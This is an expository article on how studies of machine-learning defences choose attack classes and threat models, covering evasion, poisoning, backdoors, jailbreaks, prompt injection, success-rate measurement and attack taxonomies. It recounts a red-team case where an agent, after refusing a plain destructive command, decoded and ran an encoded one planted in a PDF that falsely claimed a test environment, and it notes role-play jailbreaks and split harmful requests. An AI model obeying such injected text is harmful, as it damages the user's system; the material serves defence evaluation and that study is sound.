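# Choosing which attack classes a study of machine-learning defences should cover

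## Why a defence study cannot test every attack

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. In early work from 2004, researchers showed that spammers could get past a spam filter by adding innocent words to their messages. About ten years later, others found that small, deliberate changes to a photograph could make a deep neural network misclassify it, and the subject grew quickly. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) report more than 11,000 references between 2021 and July 2024 in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

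In a defence study, researchers attack a new or existing protection for a machine-learning system to see how often it works. They can run only a small selection of the attacks that might succeed, so the value of their result depends heavily on which ones they choose.

### The main kinds of attack

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Researchers have made adversarial examples for road-sign classifiers by putting black and white stickers on the signs. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the model's training data. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt the training data for Gmail's spam filter so that their later malicious emails would get through. A backdoor attack is a type of poisoning in which the model learns to misbehave only when a certain pattern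 appears in the input.

Other attackers want information. In model extraction, an attacker sends many queries to a company's private model and uses the answers to build a copy that performs about as well. Attackers often then study the copy to prepare attacks on the original. Privacy attacks target the training data. In membership inference, for instance, the attacker works out whether a person's record was in the training set. If the model was trained on patients with a rare disease, this can reveal the person's diagnosis.

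Language models brought two more kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user prompts a model to produce content that its developer trained it to refuse, for example by asking it to play a character without scruples. In prompt injection, the attacker's text overrides the instructions of the application or its user. The injection is direct if the attacker types it in, and indirect if the attacker plants it in a web page, email or document that the system reads later. *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), cites the EchoLeak flaw, which let an attacker extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, without the victim clicking on anything.

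Jailbreaks and injections are different attacks, though people often confuse them and some texts are both. A person who makes a translation tool write computer code has injected an instruction without bypassing the model's safety training. A role-play prompt sent directly to a model is a jailbreak but not an injection, because there is no application to override. A team that tests only jailbreaks therefore learns little about harmless-looking instructions that arrive through the wrong channel.

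### What the attacker knows, and how far an input may move

A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's parameters. This attacker can compute gradients, which show how the model's error changes as each part of the input changes, and use them to move the input in the direction that increases the error fastest. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, which may include confidence scores or be only a label. Gray-box access is anything in between. A threat model consists of assumptions about the attacker's access, goals and permitted actions.

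For images, researchers usually limit the attacker to small changes. They write the altered image as x + δ, where x is the original and δ the list of changes to its pixel values, and they require the size of δ to stay at or below a limit ε. That needs a measure of size, and the usual measures are the ℓp norms:

- ℓ₀ is the number of values that changed.
- ℓ₁ is the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs.
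- ℓ₂ is the ordinary geometric length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- ℓ∞ is the largest single change.

If an attacker brightens one pixel of a four-pixel image by 0.1 and darkens another by 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, the perturbation has an ℓ₀ size of 2, an ℓ₁ size of 0.3, an ℓ₂ size of about 0.22 and an ℓ∞ size of 0.2. An ℓ∞ limit allows faint noise over the whole image, while an ℓ₀ limit allows drastic changes to a few pixels, so a defence can work well against attacks under one limit and poorly against attacks under the other.

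The limit ε matters as much as the norm. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5 an attacker can turn any image plain grey, and then no classifier can beat guessing. The choice of ε also matters well below that extreme. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ranked defences at several values of ε and found that the order changed. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, 17 defences moved by at least five places under the ℓ₂ norm. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) similarly warns that an attack that does well at one ε may do badly at another.

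Text has no agreed equivalent of ε. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and a complete rewrite can preserve it.

### Measures of success

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. If δ*(x) is the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier mislabel x, then robust accuracy at ε is the share of inputs for which δ*(x) is larger than ε. At ε = 0, this is ordinary accuracy.

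Attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker reaches the goal, and survival is one minus that rate. For image classifiers, many but not all researchers count attack success only on inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. Under that convention, robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy multiplied by survival. For example, a classifier with 90% accuracy that withstands 60% of attacks has a robust accuracy of 54%.

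An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts. If each independent attempt on a test case succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, apply this to a published comparison of two jailbreaks that scored 89% and 31% against the same model. The higher-scoring method sampled 392 answers per request, while the other sampled one after 500 steps of optimisation. With 392 attempts, a 1% chance of success per attempt gives about a 98% chance of at least one success, so the two scores are not comparable.

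The same team sent 160 requests, without a jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model. They sent each request fifty times at a setting that makes the answers very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The team complains that some of the requests were barely harmful, so the figure is a poor guide to the model's safety, but it does show how often repetition alone can succeed.

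The average one-attempt success rate does not determine the many-attempt rate. Suppose attacks on two systems both succeed 20% of the time on a single try. In the first system, a fifth of the requests always succeed and the others never do, so the rate stays at 20% however many times the attacker tries. In the second, every request has a one in five chance of succeeding on each try, so the rate is above 99.9% after 49 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their experiments, where at higher randomness settings the single-try average mostly stayed near 20% while the best-of-49 rate climbed.

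In studies of language models, another model often judges whether an attack succeeded, and its errors can differ from one system to the next. In a worked example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems with the same true attack success rate of 50% appear to have rates of 46% and 60%, although the judge is 80% accurate on both.

### Robustness as a negative goal

Researchers can show that a classifier recognises cats by testing it on many pictures of cats. Showing that it is robust is harder, because they would have to establish that no permitted change to any of the pictures fools it. Carlini and colleagues call this a negative goal. If a defender claims that no change smaller than ε will fool the classifier on a given image, one successful change of that size disproves the claim, but a thousand failed attempts don't prove it, because the next might have worked.

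Most defenders claim a rate of robustness, and testing attacks can only put an upper bound on that rate. Suppose a classifier labels 100 test images correctly and a first attack fools it on 40 of them. Its robust accuracy is at most 60%. A second attack fools it on 30 images, ten of which had survived the first, so the bound falls to 50%. Further attacks can only lower the bound or leave it unchanged. Carlini and colleagues want each image scored against the best attack on it, because separate reports of 60% and 70% would hide the 50% bound.

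A high robust accuracy may come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and Scionis and colleagues observe that the standard test cannot show which. Past evaluations give reason to suspect a weak attack. Vassilev and colleagues describe a series of published defences that looked sound under weak attacks but later failed against more powerful ones, including adaptive attacks, which researchers design against a particular defence.

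Proofs partly solve this problem. For some classifiers, mathematicians can certify that no change below a given size will alter the label, which gives a lower bound on robustness to go with the upper bound from attacks. But the certificates cover only specific inputs and a specific kind of change, and when Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019, the best uncertified defences often had far higher estimated robustness than any certified defence. Most systems therefore have only the upper bound from attacks.

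### Too many inputs to try

One might hope to close the gap by trying everything. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a typical vocabulary has about 100,000 of them. The number of possible texts of 50 tokens is therefore 100,000 multiplied by itself 50 times:

(10^5)^50 = 10^250.

A machine that tried a billion billion texts every second would need 10^232 seconds to try every 50-token text, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. Fifty tokens is a short paragraph, and many attacks on agents are far longer.

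Random sampling cannot replace testing every attack, because attackers look for rare failures that a random sample is likely to miss. A few hundred ordinary inputs give a decent estimate of a system's accuracy on such inputs. But if the system fails on one input in a billion, a tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, and an attacker who knows where to look may need only one try.

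The number of possible attacks is only part of the difficulty. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a common ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets an attacker move each one up to eight steps in either direction. This allows roughly 10^3780 versions of one image, far more than the number of short texts. Yet researchers can search these versions fairly well, because pixel values vary almost continuously and gradients point towards the damaging changes. Text is harder to search because it comes in discrete units, and researchers have not agreed on which texts an attacker may use.

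The problem is tractable because successful attacks have structure. Damianakis and Psounis argue that prompt injections follow a fairly small number of strategies, and that a tester who makes small edits to known attacks will rarely arrive at a different strategy. As evidence, they note that only about 2% of the distinct submissions to two public attack competitions succeeded. This figure is consistent with their argument but doesn't measure how rare working attacks are, because the contestants did not sample attacks at random and faced a particular kind of system. Damianakis and Psounis treat the coverage of their scheme as a hypothesis that new attacks could refute.

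### Breadth, depth and two budgets

Anyone testing a defence has limited time and money, so they must decide which attacks to try and what to claim about the rest. If attacks fall into classes whose members share some property relevant to defence, a team can favour breadth, the number of distinct classes it tests, or depth, the effort and adaptation it puts into each class. With 12,000 queries, a team could use 1,000 on each of twelve classes or 4,000 on each of three. The first plan might miss a weakness because every attack was too weak, and the second because it left out the kind of attack that would have exposed it.

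Adding an attack to a study broadens it little if the study already includes a similar one. Carlini and colleagues give the example of two popular methods for images, the Basic Iterative Method and Projected Gradient Descent, which are nearly identical apart from a random first step. They prefer a short table of varied, carefully tuned attacks to a massive table of similar attacks that nobody has adapted to the defence. This is sound advice, but it leaves open whether a team with a little money left should add a fifth attack class or work harder on the fourth.

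The evaluation budget is the compute, funds and working time that the researchers can use for attacks. It differs from the attacker budget, which is the queries, money and time that the attacker has under the threat model. The two are easy to confuse because people often count both in queries. When Scionis and colleagues cap an evaluation at 4,000 or 12,000 queries, they limit the resources they use themselves, whereas a company that blocks any account after 1,000 queries limits the attacker.

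A study can overstate a defence's strength when the researchers make fewer attempts than the attacker can. Suppose each attempt on a language model succeeds with probability 1%, and the attacker can make 392 attempts per request but the researchers only ten. The researchers will measure a survival rate of about 90%, while the rate against the attacker will be about 2%. This mismatch is hard to avoid with white-box access, because few realistic attackers could run 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000. Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to assume an adversary who will take whatever time the best attack requires, which no research team can match. Vassilev and colleagues likewise concede that tests of language models may miss weaknesses open to attackers with "more time, resourcing, or luck". Studies should report a survival rate together with the number of attempts the threat model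 allows the attacker and the number the researchers made.

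## Bounding the threat model

A limit on attempts is only one of the limits a threat model places on an attacker. Carlini and colleagues describe a threat model as the conditions under which a defence should be secure, together with the exact guarantee its designers give, and they regard it as part of the defence. A team has to settle the threat model before choosing attacks, because it determines which attacks count against the defence.

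A scientific claim must be falsifiable, which means that some experiment could contradict it. Suppose a company says only that its image classifier is robust. A critic could make the classifier fail by flipping bits in the network's stored parameters, or by painting over the image until nobody could recognise it. If such attacks count, the claim is false, as it would be for any classifier. If the company may dismiss every successful attack as one it never meant to include, no experiment can refute the claim. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives an example that avoids both problems, in which a defender claims 90% accuracy against an attacker who has full white-box access and may change each pixel value by at most 0.031. An attack within those limits that pushed accuracy below 90% would disprove the claim.

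### Goals, knowledge and capabilities

An untargeted attacker wants any wrong answer, while a targeted attacker wants a particular one. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives the example of an intruder at a building with face recognition, who gets in only if the system mistakes him for someone with access. Malware authors likewise gain only when a detector labels a malicious program as harmless, so a team that counts errors in both directions will overstate the danger. Untargeted attacks are in principle easier, so a claim to resist them is stronger than a claim to resist targeted ones.

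The terms white-box and black-box leave much of the attacker's knowledge unspecified. A black-box attacker, for example, may send the model unlimited queries or none at all. Athalye and colleagues prefer to list what an attacker might know: the architecture, the parameters, the training algorithm, the training data, and the random values the model uses when it runs. If the parameters are secret, the list should also include whether the attacker can query the model and what the model returns.

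The attacker's capabilities determine which inputs they can submit. Carlini and colleagues write the usual limit as D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where x is the original input, x′ is the altered one and D is any measure of the difference between them. This limit suits images better than malware, because a malware author may rewrite most of a program as long as it still does its damage.

Once a team has fixed the permitted inputs, robustness has a definite value, though researchers can define it in more than one way. One definition is the average, over the test images, of the worst error that the attacker can cause:

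average of [ maximum of L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε ]

Here f is the classifier, y is the correct label and L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. If L is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, this average is one minus the robust accuracy. Another definition is the average of δ*(x) over the test images, where δ*(x) is the size of the smallest change that fools the classifier.

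The two definitions can rank classifiers differently. Suppose an attacker needs distances of 1, 1, 1 and 9 to fool classifier A on four images, and a distance of 2.5 on each of the four to fool classifier B. A has the higher average distance, 3 against 2.5, but an attacker limited to a distance of 2 fools A on three images and B on none. A team that expects an attacker with a known limit should therefore prefer the first definition.

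### How the purpose of a study changes its scope

Carlini and colleagues give three common reasons to study defences: to stop a real attacker, to measure how badly a system can fail, and to measure progress towards human ability. A team with one of these aims might reasonably leave out attacks that a team with another aim would need to cover.

A team that wants to stop vandals from fooling a self-driving car's road-sign classifier should test stickers and paint, seen from different angles and in different light. It could leave out changes to individual pixels of the camera image if vandals can reach the sign but not the car's electronics. It should also ask whether such vandals exist, since Carlini and colleagues doubt that many people have a financial motive to make cars misread signs.

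A team interested in the worst case uses the attacker to find rare failures that dirt, glare or an odd camera angle might one day cause, so its threat model should cover the whole range of such changes, even those no vandal would plausibly make. A team that compares machines with people should concentrate on changes that don't affect human judgement, whether or not anyone could make them on a real road. It also needs to test people under the same conditions, because some adversarial images fool people who see them only briefly.

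The purpose affects which inputs are in scope, but it isn't a reason to use weak attacks on them. All three teams want to know the system's greatest vulnerability within their limits, so Carlini and colleagues ask each to use adaptive attacks.

Many defences make the classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs, which is a further problem for a team protecting a real product. If a defence lowers ordinary accuracy by c percentage points and raises accuracy under attack by g points, it is worthwhile only when more than c / (c + g) of inputs come from attackers. For a defence that loses 3 points and gains 27, that threshold is 10%. Goodfellow reports a break-even point of about 7.1% for one defence on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. This calculation assumes that all errors are equally harmful, and the gain may shrink when someone finds a better attack.

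### What a defender may keep secret

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Security researchers have followed this principle ever since, and Carlini and colleagues apply it to machine learning. They think it unreasonable to assume that a defence algorithm will stay secret, even when the attacker has only black-box access. They also see no point in testing a defence against attackers who don't know it exists, since resisting them is the bare minimum.

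Kerckhoffs' principle still allows small secrets, such as the key to a cipher. Carlini and colleagues set two conditions for a secret in a machine-learning defence. The defender must be able to replace it easily if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to extract it by querying the system. A defence that makes a fresh random choice for every input can meet both conditions, provided that only the outcome is secret and not the probabilities. A defence that adds the same secret list of numbers to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker who knows what an output should have been can subtract it from the actual output to recover the list.

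Many companies keep other details secret too. In *Technical Report*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) describe commercial malware detectors that combine public features of a program, such as its system calls, with undisclosed ones, such as a reputation score. They argue that white-box tests can misrepresent the danger to such products because few attackers know as much as these tests assume.

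However, undisclosed features meet neither condition well. A company can't replace them as quickly as a key, since it would have to find new features and retrain the detector. Suciu and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker may change a secret feature indirectly or find a substitute for it.

The two groups are partly answering different questions. A defence that withstands every attack by a fully informed attacker also withstands every attack by a less informed one, so white-box testing suits a team that wants to claim security. But a researcher who wants to know how much damage a published attack would do to a particular product needs a realistic estimate of what attackers know, because white-box testing will often exaggerate the danger.

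Extra knowledge can only help an attacker, so researchers can also use it to check test results. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "hardness inversion" for results in which a defence appears more robust against a strictly stronger attacker than against a weaker one. The stronger attacker could always copy the weaker one, so such a result means the researchers haven't found the stronger attacker's best attack.

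### Attacks outside the stated model

If a defender claims robustness to changes with an ℓ₂ size of at most 1.5, a critic who wants to break the defence must stay within that limit. Carlini and colleagues say that a critic who finds adversarial examples with an ℓ∞ size below 0.1 has done useful research but has not broken the defence, because the defender made no claim about such changes. For example, changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 gives an ℓ₂ size of about 5.5, more than three times the defender's limit. One of the critic's examples would break the defence if its ℓ₂ size were also at most 1.5.

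Athalye and colleagues followed this rule when they attacked published defences. They point out that a classifier is often easy to fool if the attacker ignores the designers' limits, so they kept to those limits to show that the original evaluations were inadequate.

The rule is fair to defenders, but a team can abuse it by choosing limits so tight that nobody could break the defence within them, which makes the team's claim true but not useful. Carlini and colleagues ask teams that present a defence as a general improvement in robustness to test it against other kinds of change as well, such as rotations, shifts, common forms of image damage and random noise.

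### Limits on the attacker's computing power

Athalye and colleagues reject artificial limits on how much an attacker can compute, such as a cap below several thousand attack steps. In their view, a defence is no more robust just because producing an adversarial example against it takes ten seconds instead of one. They had seen defenders misjudge how much attackers could compute. The designers of one randomised defence had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible, and Athalye and colleagues then reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

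A seemingly generous cap on steps or queries may stop an attack before it starts to work. According to Carlini and colleagues, white-box attacks on common image datasets generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries. In some cases, researchers have needed a million steps of gradient descent.

Others want to take into account the resources an attack requires. Suciu and colleagues include a budget among the constraints on a realistic attacker, such as a maximum number of queries or poisoned training examples. Someone who wants to corrupt a system that learns from Twitter may have to pay to run a network of bots. Goodfellow says that if two models make equally many errors, security researchers should prefer the one whose errors are harder to find. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024)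 reports the number of floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) needed to generate each attack, so readers can compare the computation required even when attacks were run on different hardware.

Whether a study can reasonably limit the attacker's effort depends largely on where the attacker does the work. An attacker with a copy of the model can compute in private for as long as they like, and the defender can't stop them. If the attacker has to query a company's server, the company can count the queries, charge for them and block accounts that send too many. A study can therefore assume a query limit if the company enforces it and an attacker can't get round it by opening more accounts.

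Limits on private computation are harder to justify, but they aren't always wrong, and cryptographers depend on them. There are about 3 × 10^38 possible 128-bit keys, and a machine that tried a billion billion keys per second would need around ten trillion years to try them all. A defence that makes an attack ten times slower has a far smaller margin, and its designers can rarely rule out a faster attack.

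Reporting how much computation an attack requires avoids most of these difficulties. If one attack succeeds 60% of the time using 10^15 operations and another succeeds 70% of the time using 10^18, readers can decide whether the attackers they worry about could run the second. The researchers don't have to leave out the second attack to make the point that it takes far more computation.

### Small changes to images as a disputed bound

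The ℓp limit on changes to an image is the best-known bound in the field, and its critics doubt that it describes any real attacker. Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers on defences used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change it by at most ε. To compare these rules with real threats, Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by the inputs they may submit and looked for a realistic example of each kind.

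| What the attacker may submit | Who chooses the starting point | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An input that people can't tell from the original | Not the attacker | None found |
| An input that keeps the original's content | Not the attacker | A pirate alters a pay-per-view boxing match so that a copyright detector misses it |
| An input that arouses no suspicion | The attacker | A banned person disguises their face to enter a site with cameras and guards |
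| An input that carries some required content | The attacker | A spammer gets an advertisement past a filter |
| Any input | The attacker | A thief unlocks a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

A video pirate's viewers will put up with cropping or footage filmed off a television screen, so the pirate has no reason to make the changes invisible. A spammer can write a new message from scratch. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product that someone would want to attack only with undetectable changes and found none.

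Threat models also differ in whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker must commit to a method before the defender builds the model, the defender can train on examples of the attack and will usually win. If the defender moves first, the attacker can study the finished model, and the defence has to withstand attacks that nobody has yet designed. In repeated games, such as the one between spammers and filter companies, each side can respond to the other. A team that only replays a fixed list of old attacks is in effect making the attacker go first, so its results are weak evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who responds to it.

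Gilmer and colleagues ask anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons to give at least one convincing situation where the rules apply. They test several popular examples by asking whether an attacker with the stated goal would choose the proposed method. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign could knock it over or cover it with a bag, which requires no knowledge of machine learning. A driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras could spray the number plate with a coating that spoils photographs, whereas an adversarial plate that only caused a reading error might lead a human to check the picture.

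They also object that ℓp size is a poor guide to what people notice. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is almost invisible, but it changes many pixel values and is usually large under any ℓp norm. A defence can therefore do very well within the limit and badly just outside it. Gilmer and colleagues tested a defence for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, that had withstood many attacks under its stated ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. When they changed only the background, leaving the digits easy to read, the defence failed every time. A cruder attack, which drew a random line across the image, needed a median of only six queries to find an error. Neither attack disproved the designers' claim, but both would matter to a company that wanted to recognise altered pictures.

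"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" proposes a simple check, the test set attack, in which the attacker changes nothing and submits ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong. Many of the defences reviewed in the paper made this attack easier by increasing the error rate on ordinary images. Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of this argument and recorded his dissent in the paper. He thought the number of errors mattered less than whether an attacker could find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models.

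Carlini and colleagues agree that the ℓp model is highly limited and doesn't match real threats. They defend it as a necessary test because they think a classifier that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers, although passing the test doesn't show that it would withstand them. Goodfellow adds a practical reason to use small changes. Researchers need the correct label for every altered image, and paying people to label them is slow and expensive. If the change is small enough, the original label still applies. On this view, ε, the limit on the size of the change, should be as large as possible without changing the correct label, whether or not people can see the change.

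The claim that the test is necessary assumes that the attacker can control the model's input directly, an assumption Carlini and colleagues mention elsewhere. An attacker who can set every pixel and make large changes can also make small ones, so a defence that fails within the ℓp limit also fails against that attacker. The thief with the stolen phone has to hold a mask or picture in front of a sensor, and may not be able to produce the exact pattern that fools the model. An ℓp failure therefore suggests a weakness the thief might exploit, but does not prove that he can.

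The ℓp test has also been less useful than its inventors hoped. Goodfellow had expected that a simple solution to the small-change problem would also work on inputs that are harder to label. By 2018, the best defences had been trained directly on the test's own measure, and they didn't generalise beyond the ℓp limit. This is a good reason to treat the test as basic research, where its clear rules make comparisons easy. A team that wants to protect a product should give a real example of the threat it faces, which in most cases will lead it to a different set of attacks.

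### Why language models have no comparable bound

For an image classifier, the right answer depends on the input. Replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog isn't an attack, because "dog" is then the correct label. Researchers therefore had to require that the altered image stay close to the original, and they used ℓp norms as a rough measure of closeness. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that jailbreaks differ because the developer wants the model never to produce certain harmful content, whatever the user writes. There is no original prompt from which to measure a distance, and almost all researchers let the attacker write anything.

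The attacker may also be able to change the model. Someone with a copy of its parameters can fine-tune it (train it further) or prune it (remove some of its parts). Researchers studying image classifiers excluded such changes because anyone could ruin a classifier's accuracy by retraining it. But these attacks make sense against a language model, because a person who wants harmful information from it doesn't care if it gets worse at everything else. A study can reasonably exclude them if the company offers access only through its own servers and doesn't allow fine-tuning, but not if the developer publishes the parameters.

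Even with no limit on the text, some successful attacks are uninteresting. For example, a user who asks the model to repeat a harmful passage they supplied gets harmful output but gains nothing. Rando and colleagues say that researchers have no common standard for which prompts count as valid or new attacks.

Prompt injection has a clearer goal, since researchers can check whether an agent sent an email it shouldn't have. But the attacker can hide instructions in harmless-looking text or spread them over several turns, and almost any input the attacker controls could carry the attack. A team can still limit where the attacker's text enters. If an assistant reads incoming email but cannot browse the web, the team may exclude attacks from web pages, though the emails could still contain any wording.

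Rando and colleagues consider several objections to their pessimism. Some researchers welcome the lack of limits because it means the field has moved from toy problems to real ones. They could have invented an equivalent of the ℓp limit, such as a fixed-length addition to the start of a prompt or a maximum number of changes to a sentence, but they mostly chose not to. Others think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because the developer only has to stop certain outputs in all circumstances. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless.

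A third group points out that newer models are harder to attack and that companies now add safeguards around them. Rando and colleagues accept that this protects users, but they see little progress in making the worst attack fail, as opposed to making attacks fail on average. They also worry that outsiders can't properly test complicated systems whose workings are secret.

They recommend that each paper state its purpose explicitly. Researchers who want to expose a danger in a real product can do useful work on a loosely defined problem if the potential harm is clear and immediate. Those who want to understand robustness should choose a narrower problem with formal rules. This is close to what Gilmer and colleagues asked for in 2018, when research on images had precise rules that fitted few real attackers. Research on language models has the opposite problem, because it studies realistic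 attackers under hardly any rules.

One proposal for such rules is to limit how strange a prompt may look. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* measures this with perplexity, which is high when a text contains unlikely sequences of words. An N-gram is a run of N consecutive tokens. An N-gram model uses counts from a large body of text to estimate the probability p of each token, given the N − 1 tokens before it. For a text of T tokens, the perplexity is

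(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(−1/T).

A threat model can limit the attacker to prompts whose perplexity stays below a chosen threshold. If each of four tokens in a prompt has a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. If one of them instead has a probability of one in 10,000, the perplexity rises to about 56.

With N-grams, researchers can apply the same limit to attacks on any model and see which word sequences were rare. The calculation is also fast, because the computer only looks up counts in a table. If they calculated the probabilities with a large language model instead, the limit would depend on which model they chose, and they would struggle to explain why it had excluded a prompt.

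This bound doesn't require an original prompt, so it avoids the main difficulty with distance. It resembles the rule that an input must arouse no suspicion. It would exclude many attacks generated by optimisation, which Rando and colleagues say typically look like gibberish, but would allow a fluent role-play. Fluent prompts are a large part of the problem, though, because human experts still find the strongest jailbreaks and often write them in ordinary language. An attacker has no reason to write fluently unless the system blocks strange text, so the bound suits systems that do. Elsewhere it is mainly useful for comparing attacks on equal terms.

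### Finding limits that a paper leaves unstated

Researchers often assume limits without mentioning them, and a team that borrows an attack from an earlier paper may borrow its assumptions too. Suciu and colleagues developed the FAIL model to find such gaps. The letters stand for four things that vary between attackers:

- Features: which properties of the input the attacker knows the system uses.
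- Algorithm: what the attacker knows about the learning method and its parameters.
- Instances: which training examples the attacker has.
- Leverage: which features the attacker can change.

For each of the four, a reader can check whether the paper specifies the attacker's limits and whether the researchers tested the effect of those limits. If an attack depends on something the paper doesn't specify, the paper contains an implicit assumption. If the paper specifies a limit but the researchers never varied it, the reader can't tell how much the limit matters.

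Suciu and colleagues applied these questions to nine studies of attacks. Five contained at least one implicit assumption, and all five left out leverage. For example, several well-known attacks on image classifiers require the attacker to be able to change every pixel, but the papers didn't say so. That assumption is safe for an attacker who uploads an image file but not for one who puts stickers on a road sign. The other four studies stated all the relevant limits but left the effect of at least one untested.

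For defences, the questions are whether the designers keep something secret and whether they make something harder to attack. Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), for example, defends against poisoning by removing training examples that noticeably reduce the model's accuracy. Suciu and colleagues found that its designers relied on a secret training set and hadn't examined attackers who were well informed in other ways. They then built a poisoning attack in which each example does little damage by itself, but together the examples make the model misclassify one chosen target. Most of these examples got past RONI. Asking what an attacker could still do without seeing the training set would have given a team good reason to test this kind of attack.

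## How taxonomies divide attacks into classes

Even a narrow threat model allows more attacks than a team can run, so the team has to choose some attacks to represent others. A taxonomy sorts attacks into classes along one or more axes. If the attacks in a class are similar in relevant ways, the team can learn something about the rest by testing a few.

Two attacks can share a goal but act at different stages of a model's life. For example, one person might put stickers on a stop sign so that a car's classifier misreads it, while another slips doctored pictures into the training data for the same purpose. A defender who screens the training data may catch the doctored pictures but won't protect against the stickers, so a class containing both attacks would be a poor guide to what this defender should test.

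Most taxonomies use one or more of these axes:

- Life-cycle stage: whether the attacker acts while developers are training the model or after people have started using it.
- Goal: what the attacker wants to damage, obtain or control.
- Access: what the attacker can see or change.
- Delivery channel: how the attacker's input reaches the system, for example by email or through a web page.
- Construction: how the attacker builds the input, apart from what it asks for and how it arrives.

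An attacker who copies the text of a malicious email onto a web page changes the attack's channel but not its construction. Rewriting the email may change the construction, but the channel is still email.

### One incident under five schemes

In October 2024 the security company HiddenLayer demonstrated an attack on Claude Computer Use, Anthropic's system for operating a computer on a user's behalf. The user asked Claude to follow the setup instructions in a PDF, which contained a destructive command. Claude rejected the plain command. The attack worked when the PDF contained an encoded version, told Claude to decode and run it, and falsely claimed that the computer was a test environment.

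The table shows how five schemes classify this attack. Three come from large organisations: the US standards institute NIST, the research non-profit MITRE, and OWASP, a volunteer body for software security. The fourth is PIAtlas, from Damianakis and Psounis's survey of prompt injection. The fifth is a set of nine dimensions that Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Devil is in the Context*.

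| Scheme | What it sorts by | Classification of the incident |
|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy | System type, life-cycle stage, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge | Indirect prompt injection against a generative system in use, aimed at availability or integrity |
| MITRE ATLAS | Steps of an attack and the methods used for each | Indirect prompt injection as one step towards running a destructive command |
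| OWASP Top 10 | Priority of the risk | Prompt injection, the top risk |
| PIAtlas | Construction | Instruction manipulation, obfuscation and scenario framing |
| Nine dimensions | The attack, the user's task and the system together | Untrusted source, one piece, visible, needs decoding, unconditional, no lasting change to the agent, on topic, adds an action, preserves the user's task |

Damianakis and Psounis, and Chang and colleagues, gave the incident the labels in the last two rows. The labels in the first three rows come from applying the older schemes' published categories to it.

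A team that had tested only this attack would choose different attacks to add depending on which scheme it used. With the NIST taxonomy, it might add an attack on privacy or on the training data. With PIAtlas, the obvious gap would be text that imitates a system message, and with the nine dimensions, it might be an attack that changes the agent's memory.

The two newer schemes also classify hidden text differently. An attacker can write an instruction in invisible characters that the model still receives. Damianakis and Psounis count this as obfuscation, the same class as encoding. Chang and colleagues give the two nearly opposite labels, treating invisible characters as hidden but readable once revealed, and encoded text on a page as visible but unreadable until decoded. Both choices are reasonable, since invisible and encoded text can each get past a detector that expects plain English,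 but a human reviewer needs a different tool for each.

### The NIST, MITRE and OWASP schemes

In the current edition of the NIST taxonomy, dated March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues first separate predictive systems, such as image classifiers, from generative ones, such as language models. They then describe attacks by life-cycle stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Their index groups attacks mainly by the property the attacker violates: availability (whether people can use the system), integrity (whether it behaves as it should) or privacy (whether it keeps information secret). It has separate headings for supply chain attacks and, in generative systems, for misuse.

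The document is meant to give people who write standards and practice guides a common language. Vassilev and colleagues describe the terminology as a non-exhaustive starting point, and they make no recommendation about how much risk to accept. A team can use the taxonomy to check whether it has forgotten a whole area. For example, researchers who study jailbreaks of a model that learns from customers' data would find data poisoning and backdoors in the index.

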